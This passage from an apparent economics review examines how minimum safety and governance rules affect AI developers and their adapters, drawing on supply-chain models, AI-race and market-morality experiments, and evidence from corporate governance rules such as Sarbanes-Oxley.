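| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At least 0.9 from Elm | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| At least 1.2 from Elm | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| At least 0.6 from Alder | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| At least 0.6 from Alder and 1.2 in the final product | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Before the law, Alder could not shift its work to Elm. Elm would have added 0.5 whatever Alder did, so any cut by Alder would have reduced both the product's safety and Alder's revenue. Under the law, Elm must make up any shortfall from the minimum. In this example, a minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, because Alder would lose more revenue by cutting its work than it would save. A minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety to that minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that a range where the law lowers safety exists for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share.

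A strict rule on Elm alone does raise safety. With the minimum set at 1.2, the product is as safe as under the pair of rules in the last row, but Elm does nearly all the safety work and earns nothing. The firms' combined payoff is 1.19 instead of 1.68, because the work costs more when one firm does most of it than when two firms share it. An adapter with slightly higher costs than Elm would leave the market.

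### Two minimums as a mutual commitment

Alder and Elm would both prefer the outcome in the last row, but they can't reach it by agreement. Suppose each promises to add 0.6. Once Alder has done so, Elm does better by adding only 0.5, which earns it 0.85 instead of 0.84. Alder would then earn 0.74, less than it earned with no agreement. Alder expects this, so it also adds only 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party gains by breaking the agreement even though both would prefer that it be kept.

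The two minimums prevent Elm from stopping at 1.1 and Alder from leaving the work to Elm. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest that it may explain why some companies ask for regulation. It resembles the law that holds a founder to a promise to investors, except that here the promise is between two companies.

Each firm's safety work also creates an externality, because half the revenue from it goes to the other firm. Correcting this externality creates a gain, whereas a rule on monitoring in Acharya and Volpin's model only moves money from managers to owners. If the regulator makes Alder responsible for half the required safety, any final minimum between 1 and 3 leaves both firms better off than no rule, and 2 is best for them. If the minimum is above 4, both would give up the product. These results leave out harm to outsiders, which could justify a stricter minimum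 than the firms would want.

A governance rule would work as this kind of commitment only if Elm could rely on it. A legal duty to complete certain tests before handing over a model might be enough.

Laufer and colleagues also examine a version in which buyers pay for performance as well as safety. In one example with a builder and three adapters, a minimum safety level of 1.2 on the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe, and adding a minimum of 0.8 on the builder prevents this. When a firm finds it expensive to work on both qualities at once, a minimum on the builder leads the builder to specialise in safety while the adapter works on performance, and a minimum on the adapter reverses these roles.

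### What changes when the firms negotiate the split

The example keeps the revenue split at half and half. In the paper, the firms negotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule and before either invests, and the result depends on how they bargain.

If Alder and Elm choose the split that gives them the largest combined payoff, the minimum of 0.9 on Elm still backfires, even though Alder keeps contributing to safety. Alder takes about 89 percent of the revenue and adds 0.45 of the safety, while Elm adds the other 0.45 and makes no profit. Under Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two payoffs, Alder's share falls to 20 percent and safety stays at 1.0. With that share, Alder adds too little safety to gain from leaving the work to Elm.

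Under Nash bargaining the rule backfires only between about 0.93 and 1.0, a much narrower range than with a fixed split. Laufer and colleagues solve the version with performance for a wide range of minimums and find that regulation backfires under all three bargaining rules they compare, again where the adapter's minimum is just below the unregulated level. Their warning is most convincing for rules that write current practice into law with a small margin, which companies are also least likely to resist.

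### Competing adapters

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, views weak rules more favourably. In Tsoy's model, one builder supplies several competing adapters, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the builder, suffers the fine or loss of reputation. Both the builder and the agencies can reduce such accidents by giving the chatbot more safety training.

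Each agency aims for a particular total amount of training. If doubling the amount halves the accident costs that training can reduce, the target is:

k = √(Ab/λ)

Here b measures those accident costs, λ is the price of a unit of training, and A is the amount by which an agency's profit rises when its costs fall. Competition makes A larger than it would be for the industry as a whole, because an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is a loss to them. Adapters therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit.

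Whether they invest too much from everyone else's point of view is a separate question. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with similar services (a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). In each row, 100 is the amount of training that would maximize industry profit. The last column assumes that accidents cause customers as much uncompensated harm as they cost the agencies, and that training can reduce all of that harm.

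| Number of agencies | Best for industry profit | Chosen by the agencies | Best for profit and customers, harm left out | Best with harm to customers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 129 | 138 | 182 |
| 5 | 100 | 191 | 176 | 239 |

Five agencies do nearly twice as much training as would be best for the industry, and slightly more than would be best for the industry and its customers together if accidents harmed nobody else. But they do too little once uncompensated harm to customers is included. Tsoy points out that safer products sell more, so if training can't prevent most of the harm, extra safety can increase the number of accidents by increasing sales.

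*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the companies that put AI to use. It treats checking AI systems as work that also produces tools and knowledge for other companies. A company that bears only part of the harm and receives only part of this benefit checks too little, and as its share of the harm approaches zero, it stops checking altogether. Tsoy's adapters have stronger incentives because they pay for their accidents and keep the whole benefit of their own training.

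More competition can also reduce safety in Tsoy's model. Going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety each one aims for by about 20 percent, because each sells less. Qian and colleagues find a related effect in another supply-chain model, where lower prices reduce what adapters earn from improving a product, so they have less incentive to improve it. In that model, policies that make firms compete on quality always help customers, while policies that make them compete on price help customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive.

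### A builder that is paid for only part of its work

The builder's safety training benefits every adapter, but the builder negotiates its fees after it has paid for the training, so it can recover only part of the value it created. Tsoy concludes that the builder may invest too little, even though the adapters together would gain by paying it to do more. No single adapter has a reason to pay for a benefit its rivals would share.

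The shortfall can be large. Suppose the builder captures half the gain in each negotiation and charges a flat subscription, and that quadrupling its general training only doubles the value of that training to adapters. If adapters also do some training, the builder does a quarter of the general training that would be best for the industry. Charging by usage widens the shortfall, because higher usage fees leave the builder with a smaller share of the gain.

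A moderate minimum safety level for the builder corrects this and raises industry profit, but it doesn't necessarily make the product safer. While adapters are still adding training of their own, they cut it by as much as the builder improves, so total safety stays at their target. The minimum raises final safety only if it is higher than that target. A lower minimum saves money because the builder does once what each adapter would otherwise do separately.

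### Why the two models disagree

A weak minimum safety level for adapters has no effect in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of simple quadratic costs and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The firms in their model do bargain, however, although they do so before they invest.

The results depend mostly on two assumptions, one of which is how an adapter reacts to a careless builder. Elm adds 0.5 whatever Alder does, so a law that forces Elm to add more gives Alder an opportunity. Tsoy's adapters already make up for any shortfall until they reach their target, so a legal minimum below that target doesn't change what they do and gives the builder no opportunity.

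The other assumption concerns when payment is settled. Alder's share is fixed before it does any safety work, so it keeps half the revenue however much of that work it leaves to Elm. In Tsoy's model, a builder that neglects safety has a less valuable model to sell and must accept a lower fee.

In the example, changing only the timing stops the rule from backfiring. Suppose Elm keeps the sales revenue and, once Alder has finished its work, agrees to pay Alder half of what will remain after Elm's own safety costs. Under this arrangement, Alder adds 0.5 and Elm adds 1.0, for a final safety of 1.5. If a law required a final safety of at least 1.4 from Elm, Alder would keep adding 0.5, because stopping work would reduce its payoff from 0.75 to 0.42.

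Neither timing fits every contract. A company that buys access to a finished model agrees on a price after the builder has done its safety work, as Tsoy assumes. A partnership that fixes each side's share of revenue before the model exists is closer to Laufer and colleagues' game, and a regulator should worry more about a weak rule there. Tsoy's result also requires adapters to know how safe the model is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies using AI may be unaware of limitations found earlier in the supply chain. If adapters can't tell a carefully trained model from a carelessly trained one, they won't pay more for the careful one, and the builder loses its reason to invest in safety.

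### Strict rules and exit

In Tsoy's model, strict legal minimums raise safety but reduce profit. Suppose using the AI is worth 10 to an adapter before safety costs. Accidents cost 4 divided by the total units of safety training, each unit costs 1, and the builder has already done one unit. The adapter chooses a total of 2, which leaves a gain of 7 for the adapter and the builder to share. A legal minimum of 4 cuts the gain to 6, and a minimum of 8 cuts it to 2.5. If the minimum is above about 10.6, the adapter does better without AI.

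A strict minimum safety level for the builder can drive it out of the market if its fees no longer cover the cost of training. Its exit would affect every adapter at once, whereas a strict rule for one industry's adapters would leave the builder its other customers. Tsoy suggests subsidies as an alternative because they raise both safety and profit, but taxpayers would have to fund them.

### Which company the rule should cover

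*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of liability for accidents, under which the party that can reduce harm most cheaply should bear the loss. If several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting any one from liability encourages it to do too little.

Tsoy finds a case in which the exemption doesn't matter. If a regulator moves part of the adapters' existing liability to the builder, the builder raises its fees by enough to compensate, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. This result depends on contracts that set the adapter's safety training as well as the price. Adding new liability, rather than moving existing liability, raises safety when training can prevent most accidents.

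For ordinary product failures, the two models together support rules on both companies over a weak rule on adapters alone. The builder can do general safety work once for everybody, and the adapter knows how customers will use the product. A rule on the builder also guards against the regulation backfiring if the regulator has misjudged how the firms share revenue.

They are much less informative about catastrophes. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become less frequent with more training data. Adapters in the model care about safety because accidents cost them money, but a travel agency would have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that nobody would trace to its chatbot. A rule on adapters also could not reach a dangerous model that Alder was still using only inside the company.

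## Experiments on competition and risky choices

Formal race models assume that developers calculate how to respond to their rivals. Experiments can test whether people with similar incentives behave that way, although the players are usually students or online volunteers competing for small sums. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, reports the experiment closest to AI development.

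### An AI race for two players

Participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

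A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

The table compares what these rules imply for a race of the expected length, nine rounds, with what participants did from the second round on.

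| Maximum risk, % | Expected points, both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0 |
| 60 | 59 | 27 | 103 | 55.8 |
| 90 | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56.4 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe almost equally often at both risk levels, and those who picked risky gambles did not choose it more often than those who picked cautious ones.

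Unsafe play was about eight percentage points more common in the 10 percent risk condition. But the researchers added this condition later, after the first results had surprised them, and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent. The difference in Unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics and allow for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

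The players also responded to risk less than a calculating player would. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at 90 percent risk the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival, which would keep both players Safe throughout. At that risk level, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The researchers' model comes close to the observed behaviour only when they add a lot of random noise.

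### Responding to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind the experiment's main findings after their predictions had failed. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round, with a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression, or an odds ratio of about 1.83. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an Unsafe move by the rival raises the probability to about 65 percent. This estimate applies to players who had just played Safe and were at an average position in the race.

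The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The researchers also preregistered a regression that allows for differences between pairs in their general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.33, and is not quite significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.057). The same move by a rival would then raise a 50 percent probability of Unsafe play to only 57 percent. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect some pairs being more reckless than others, rather than players responding to each other.

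The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is hard to separate from temperament, because a player can get a full step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival.

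Players who trailed also had a financial reason to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points a round without danger. A self-interested player would do this even if they did not mind losing. A trailing AI developer differs because its accidents can ruin it whether or not it is winning.

### Private costs and rivals' conduct

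A regulator can make risk more expensive for the firm that takes it, for instance through liability or penalties for managers. It can also constrain the firm's rivals, through a speed rule or a compulsory test before release. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should concentrate on competitive pressure rather than individual risk alone. Their experiment partly supports this conclusion, but it varied only the private risk. They describe the link between a rival's moves and a player's choices as an association, because those choices depended on the whole history of the race.

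If the association is causal, stopping one player's Unsafe move also makes the other player less likely to choose Unsafe next, by between 7 and 15 percentage points in the example above. A rule that bound only Alder would then also make Birch a little more careful, but only if Birch could see the change. Participants learned their rival's decision, progress and accumulated risk after every round, while an AI developer may know little about how a competitor tests its unreleased models.

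The payoffs may explain why higher private risk had so little effect. Raising the maximum setback risk from 10 to 90 percent greatly reduced expected payoffs when both players were reckless, but a player who chose Unsafe once against a cautious rival still expected 99 points instead of 59. Even in the most dangerous condition, one Unsafe move in nine carried a setback risk of only 10 percent, and it won the whole prize. The risk from that single move would have to be about 47 percent before it was no longer worthwhile. Private penalties might therefore work if they were large from the first violation, but the experiment tested only penalties that started small and grew with repetition.

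The experiment also left out most of what a governance rule would address. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no externality. Each company was one person, with no board to overrule the decision and no manager whose bonus depended on speed. The gambling task did not predict behaviour, so replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change little, but a single choice among small gambles is a crude measure of how someone would run a company.

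### Does competing make people behave worse?

Every participant in the AI race had a rival, so the experiment has no comparison group to show whether people would have acted more safely without one. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design experiments that each had a competitive and a non-competitive version, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. Each team chose how to create competition and measure moral behaviour.

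On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm.

The results also varied far more between designs than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment, including the one on the AI race.

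One of the 45 teams had participants compete in a number-guessing game and then gave them a chance to be dishonest. Only the losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, the team wrote in The Conversation (2023). The team suggested that being at a disadvantage may corrupt people more than competition does. This finding was also exploratory, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared. Still, a regulator worried about developers desperate to catch up would look first at those in third or fourth place, which small-firm exemptions would often cover.

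### When a trade harms somebody else

Frontier AI may also harm people who have no part in the race. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studies this kind of harm in a laboratory market. Firms could make a product cheaply and impose a loss on a third party, or pay more to make a version that reduced the loss. In the Swiss sessions, many firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful version, which sold at a higher price. Competition did not drive out the firms that made it, because some consumers were willing to pay more for it.

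That protection works only if customers know which product causes harm and care about its victims. A company that buys an AI model may do neither. The harm in the laboratory was also certain and tied to a particular purchase, whereas one customer's subscription raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by too little to notice.

A better-known experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) seemed to show that markets weaken moral restraint. They offered people €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. About 46 percent accepted when deciding alone, compared with 76 percent of sellers who bargained with a buyer in a market. But the people deciding alone chose once, while the market ran for ten rounds, and the researchers counted each seller's lowest acceptable price in any round. Repetition alone could create a large gap on that measure, since someone with a 10 percent chance of accepting in each round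 has a 65 percent chance of accepting at least once in ten rounds.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of bargaining in a market from the effect of repetition. Pairs of participants could share 20 Swiss francs, but only if the experimenters cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some participants bargained in a market and others decided alone, and within each group some did so once and others ten times. Repetition lowered concern for the patient, but bargaining in a market did not.

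For AI developers, the result suggests paying somewhat less attention to whether a company has competitors and more to how often it is tempted to release a model early. Alder's safety committee may resist pressure for an early release in March and give in to the same pressure in September. A monopolist that released models as often would also face the temptation, although it might have less reason to hurry without a rival.

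### Caps, taxes and a minimum wage

Some experimenters have imposed rules on competing players and measured the results. In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1983) set up markets with six buyers and six sellers in which every trade reduced the earnings of all the other traders. Participants could see this harm but still traded about 24 units per round, as standard theory predicts for people who ignore it. Trading 13 units would have been best for the group.

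Plott then tested three remedies in two sessions each. The first capped the market at 13 trades, first come, first served. The second taxed each sale by the harm it would do at the best level of trade. The third required sellers to hold one of 13 tradable licences. Efficiency in the table is the group's total earnings as a percentage of the highest possible total, averaged over all rounds after the second. A negative figure means the harm exceeded the gains from trade.

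| Rule | Efficiency, % |
|---|---|
| None | −44.5 |
| Cap of 13 trades | 34.4 |
| Tax on each sale | 93.3 |
| 13 tradable licences | 98.3 |

The cap produced the right amount of trade but wasted most of the possible gain. Traders rushed to claim one of the 13 places, and those who got in were often not those with the most to gain. If a regulator approved a fixed number of large AI training runs each year, first come, first served, Alder and Birch would similarly race for permission. A speed rule that sets the same limit for every developer avoids this problem.

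Plott compared what each of the 12 participants earned under the different rules and calculated that a majority would have voted for the cap, even though it was the least efficient of the three remedies. Companies' support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one available, even when it is better than no rule.

The tax worked purely by raising private costs, so its success helps in interpreting the AI race. It was certain, applied equally to every sale, and at about 35 cents exceeded the gains from the trades it was meant to stop. The setback risk in the AI race was uncertain and, for a single Unsafe move, small compared with the prize. The two experiments suggest that private costs can change behaviour when they outweigh what a competitor gains from one more risky step. For catastrophic AI risks, a penalty that large may be more than any company could pay.

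*Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?* (Danz, Engelmann and Kübler, 2020) reports an experiment that is closer to a governance floor, because it imposed a legal minimum on two competing firms. Each group had one consumer, two firms and two workers. The firms set prices and wages, the consumer chose where to buy, and the workers could only accept the wage they were given. After 20 of the 40 rounds, the experimenters introduced or abolished a minimum wage of 3 or 6 points per unit sold. The study had 640 participants.

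Without a minimum wage, firms offered about 3.5 on average, whereas purely selfish players would have driven wages to zero. Offers were higher partly because some consumers bought from the more expensive firm when it paid its worker better. Introducing a minimum of 6 raised the average offer to 6.9 and doubled the workers' earnings, mostly at the consumer's expense and partly at the firms'. As long as the consumer bought all ten units available each round, the minimum only moved money between the players, as a governance floor does in Acharya and Volpin's model when it cuts managers' pay.

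The law also weakened voluntary restraint. At given prices and wages, consumers became 11 percentage points less likely to buy from the more expensive firm after a minimum wage of 3 took effect, and 25 points less likely after a minimum of 6. Workers still gained overall, and even the minimum of 3, which was below the average wage firms had been offering, raised that average to 4.7. The minimum of 3 did not backfire the way a weak safety minimum can in Laufer and colleagues' model, because the competing firms had no partner to shift the cost to.

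A minimum governance requirement could weaken voluntary pressure in the same way, and the loss might be harder to make up. A law requiring Alder to have an audit team might persuade customers and staff that they no longer needed to ask about safety, yet it would not guarantee any particular level of safety, whereas the minimum wage guaranteed workers a known amount on every unit sold.

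## Evidence from governance rules in other industries

The governance externality justifies a legal floor on governance only if competition for managers weakens governance, weak governance at one company raises pay at others, and the floor lowers pay. Researchers have tested these claims mostly on companies listed in the United States. Some have also studied what governance rules cost small companies and, more important for AI, whether the rules protect anyone besides shareholders.

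### Better managers and weaker boards

In 2016, more than half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a chief executive who also chaired the board. Investors often regard this double role as weak governance, because the board is supposed to monitor the chief executive. Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin (2021) argue in *Competition for Managers and Corporate Governance* that companies offer the chair to win the best candidates for chief executive.

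A 2018 draft of the study covers 2,982 chief executives at 1,783 companies between 1996 and 2013. Acharya and colleagues found that companies combined or separated the roles of chief executive and chair in 58.1 percent of the years in which they changed chief executive, but in only 7.6 percent of other years. This timing suggests that the chair is part of the hiring package, since a chief executive who had to build up power slowly would become chair later. Companies were also 13.6 percent more likely to move towards combining the roles when the new chief executive was more able than the previous one than when they were less able. The researchers measured ability by how efficiently a company turned its inputs into revenue, after allowing for its size, age and market share.

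If competition explains this pattern, the pattern should be weaker where chief executives have few other offers. Acharya and colleagues identified such industries by the share of chief executives hired from within the industry, including those promoted inside their own company. Where that share was high, they found no link between ability and the double role. They also found none in planned handovers, in which a company prepares a successor for years and doesn't have to bid for anyone.

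The ability measure averages a chief executive's whole time at the company, including the years after the appointment, so the same pattern would appear without any competition if holding both jobs simply helped people run companies well. A second measure, meant to address this problem, uses how well each person's previous job had paid compared with similar jobs, and it gives a similar result (10.6 percent). But someone who is good at negotiating a salary may also be good at negotiating for the chair.

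Earlier drafts made a broader claim. In the 2013 version, Acharya and colleagues found better chief executives both at companies with the double role and at companies with more legal defences against shareholders, and the relationship was stronger in industries that hired more often from outside the company. The published version limits the claim to the double role, which may not be a serious weakness in governance. Several studies have found that separating the roles has no clear effect on company performance. Acharya and colleagues explain this by arguing that better managers offset the weaker monitoring at companies with the double role, but the results would look the same if it hardly mattered who chaired the board.

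The finding about competition is hard to extend to AI. Developers that recruit mainly from one another would have a high share of hires from within the industry, so this measure would class them as facing little competition even while they bid fiercely for the same people. In addition, a company can offer the chair only to its chief executive, so the evidence doesn't show whether companies relax controls to attract researchers.

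### One company's governance and another's pay bill

The 2011 draft contains the most direct test of the governance externality. Acharya and colleagues used American data from 1993 to 2007 to compare each chief executive's pay with governance at companies of similar size, two from each of 49 industries. They measured governance with the G-Index, which counts 24 kinds of provision that restrict shareholders' rights. Pay was 5 percent higher when a company's own governance was one standard deviation weaker, and 2.5 percent higher when its competitors' governance was one standard deviation weaker. For a chief executive earning $4 million, the second effect is $100,000 a year.

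Both results have the sign that the theory predicts, but the second is fragile. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the estimates were similar in size but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how rarely governance changes. When they measured governance by the double role instead, the results lost significance after they controlled for board composition or the chief executive's characteristics.

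Matching by size creates another problem because two companies of the same size in the same year have nearly the same competitors, so the measure of competitors' governance depends heavily on a company's own size. Large companies pay more for many reasons. Acharya and colleagues control for size, but if pay doesn't rise with size exactly as they model it, some of the effect of size could be mistaken for an effect of competitors' governance.

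Even the link between a company's governance and its own chief executive's pay is disputed. *CEO Pay Redux* finds no significant change in the amount or form of chief executives' pay when companies adopted takeover defences, which make up much of the G-Index. If these defences don't affect pay at the company that adopts them, they seem unlikely to raise pay at its rivals.

The estimate is also for a shift across dozens of competitors at once. In an industry with only a few developers, each one's governance could affect the others more, but nobody has measured this in AI. A 2.5 percent gain is small to weigh against the cost of a mandatory audit team.

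### How governance practices spread

One company's governance could affect another's even if pay plays no part. Albuquerque, Brandão-Marques and colleagues (2018), in *International Corporate Governance Spillovers*, studied how rivals' governance changed when a foreign company bought a local one. They followed 6,691 companies outside the United States from 2005 to 2014 and scored each on 16 features of its board, audit, takeover defences and pay. When the buyer came from a country with stronger investor protection, governance improved at other companies in the acquired company's country and industry.

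The improvement was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in such takeovers raised rivals' scores by 2.5 percent of a standard deviation, or 5.5 percent in the most competitive industries. To check that takeovers were the cause, the researchers predicted them from changes in tariffs, imports and American merger activity. The estimated improvement was then 2.8 percentage points instead of about 0.2, but with a margin of error from 0.1 to 5.5. Rivals' market value also rose in the main analysis, but not in this check.

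Albuquerque and colleagues attribute the spread to competition between products. They also tested whether competition for chief executives could explain it, by checking whether takeovers from countries with higher executive pay had a different effect. They found no sign of this, but the estimate was far too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect (p = 0.883). Still, the best evidence for spillovers between rivals doesn't support competition for chief executives as the channel, and Acharya and Volpin's argument depends on that channel.

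American laws on shareholder lawsuits provide another test. Shareholders can sometimes sue managers on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), but many states have adopted "universal demand" laws, which require them to ask the board to sue first. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Marcus 2021) describes a study of companies that were not covered by these laws but shared directors with companies that were. Marcus and three co-authors measured governance with the E-Index, which counts six provisions that protect managers from shareholders. For every point the laws added to the index at covered companies, it rose by a third of a point at the companies linked to them.

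Directors appear to have learned from one another, since the effect was larger when the shared director sat on the governance committee and smaller when the other directors had more experience, especially of takeover attempts. Marcus also suggests that directors may have wanted a reputation for being friendly to management, which would help them find other board seats. That would be an effect of competition for jobs among directors rather than managers.

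The design depends on the laws having reduced the risk of litigation, as more than twenty studies had assumed. They may not have. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Toynbee and three colleagues (2021) collected derivative suits against listed American companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant change in their number after states adopted the laws. Such suits were rare in those states before and after. They also found some changes in governance and pay, but these disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and many had begun before the laws passed.

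This criticism weakens the claim that the laws started the spread of practices between linked companies. If governance was already changing at the covered companies, the linked companies may have been responding to the same pressures. The criticism doesn't directly refute Marcus's finding, since practices could still have spread between the companies for some other reason.

Companies also copy those they compare themselves with. American companies name a group of peers when they set executive pay, and *Peer Group Governance* (Nili, 2026) examines the groups named by S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2021. When a company's peers adopted a practice such as electing every director annually, the company was more likely to adopt it later. The same pattern did not appear for similar companies that it had not named. Directors and company lawyers confirmed in interviews that they watch their peers,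 although the paper describes the statistical result as a correlation, not proof of cause.

Copying between companies could extend the benefits of a minimum governance standard to companies the law doesn't cover, but it doesn't show that companies choose too little governance. Practices that entrench managers also seem to spread through copying, and a safety committee that exists mainly on paper could too.

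### Board rules and executive pay

After a series of accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, the two main American stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, tested whether the stricter standard lowered CEO pay by comparing companies that had to change their boards with companies that already met it. Pay fell by about 17 percent more at the companies that had to change.

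The fall was largest where the board had no major outside shareholder and where institutional investors held scattered stakes, which fits the idea that the rule led to monitoring that owners had not provided. In a 2006 draft, Chhaochharia and Grinstein then put the fall at 20 to 25 percent and traced it to stock options, which also fits the theory that monitoring replaces incentive pay.

Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, found that two of the 865 companies, Apple under Steve Jobs and the watchmaker Fossil under Kosta Kartsotis, accounted for 74 percent of the 17 percent effect. Without these two, the effect falls to about 4 percent.

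Two companies can matter this much because researchers usually compare pay on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage changes alike. On that scale, a cut from $10 million to $1,000 counts as much as 10 percent cuts at 87 companies. A founder with a large shareholding may accept a token salary for reasons unrelated to the board, and that one decision can look like a general fall in pay.

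Guthrie and colleagues also studied a separate requirement that the committee setting executive pay be independent. They found that it increased total pay, especially at companies whose shareholders monitored effectively. If independent directors were restraining overpaid managers, pay should have fallen. The result is closer to Hermalin and Weisbach's prediction that managers demand higher pay in return for extra scrutiny.

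Neither study could measure the governance externality. The comparison assumes that the rule left pay unchanged at companies that already complied, but if governance has spillovers, their pay should have fallen too. In the worked example of Acharya and Volpin's model, raising monitoring from 0.30 to 0.45 at Alder alone cuts pay by 0.09 at Alder and by 0.045 at Birch. A researcher who compared the two would find a difference of 0.045, half the true effect on Alder, and would miss Birch's saving. A small measured effect therefore doesn't disprove the externality, but it doesn't support it either.

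Some evidence also suggests that managers leave when controls tighten. Acharya and colleagues cite Bach and Metzger (2013), who found that highly talented chief executives left after unexpected improvements in governance. If a floor covered only some AI developers, those developers might lose people to start-ups or foreign companies outside the law. The floor would then reduce pay partly by driving away the people who earned the most.

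### Small companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley cutoff

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a clear example of a legal minimum for internal governance. It requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to check the assessment. American regulators repeatedly postponed it for companies whose public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) was below $75 million. Researchers could therefore compare similar companies with and without the obligation.

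In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies that had to comply with Section 404 to companies that did not. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, which suggests that managers were less able to exaggerate them. But the companies' audit fees nearly doubled, and Iliev concluded that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

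Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. Compared with similar companies, those below the size limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which would hold down the share price.

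An example with invented numbers shows why owners might want this. Suppose compliance costs $700,000 a year, equivalent to a single payment of $7 million at a 10 percent discount rate. A company just below the cutoff has a project that would add $5 million to its value but push it over the cutoff. Its owners would lose $2 million by going ahead, so they turn down a good project. Staying below the cutoff on purpose also complicates research on its effects, because when companies can choose their side, those on one side may differ from those on the other in other ways.

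Dicks's model predicts that when a governance rule binds, small companies lose value and large companies gain it, and the gain to large companies is the reason for having the rule. Iliev's finding fits the predicted loss to small companies, but it can't show whether large companies gained.

Kastiel and Nili (*The Corporate Governance Gap*, 2022) argue that small companies need more attention from regulators. They compared small listed companies with the S&P 500 over twenty years and found a 30 percent gap in the use of annual elections for all directors and a 60 percent gap in majority voting for directors. Shareholders concentrate on large companies, which received 70 percent of shareholder proposals. Kastiel and Nili doubt that the needs of small companies explain the whole difference. They point out that a small oil driller can cause enormous environmental damage.

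For AI, what the cutoff measures may matter more than where it is set. If a law exempted developers below a certain revenue, a company could postpone charging customers or split itself in two while still training dangerous models. If the cutoff depended on the computing power used in training, some developers would keep their models just below it. That could be a benefit if smaller models are safer, but it would also encourage developers to make models more capable without exceeding the cutoff.

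### What happens when companies publish pay

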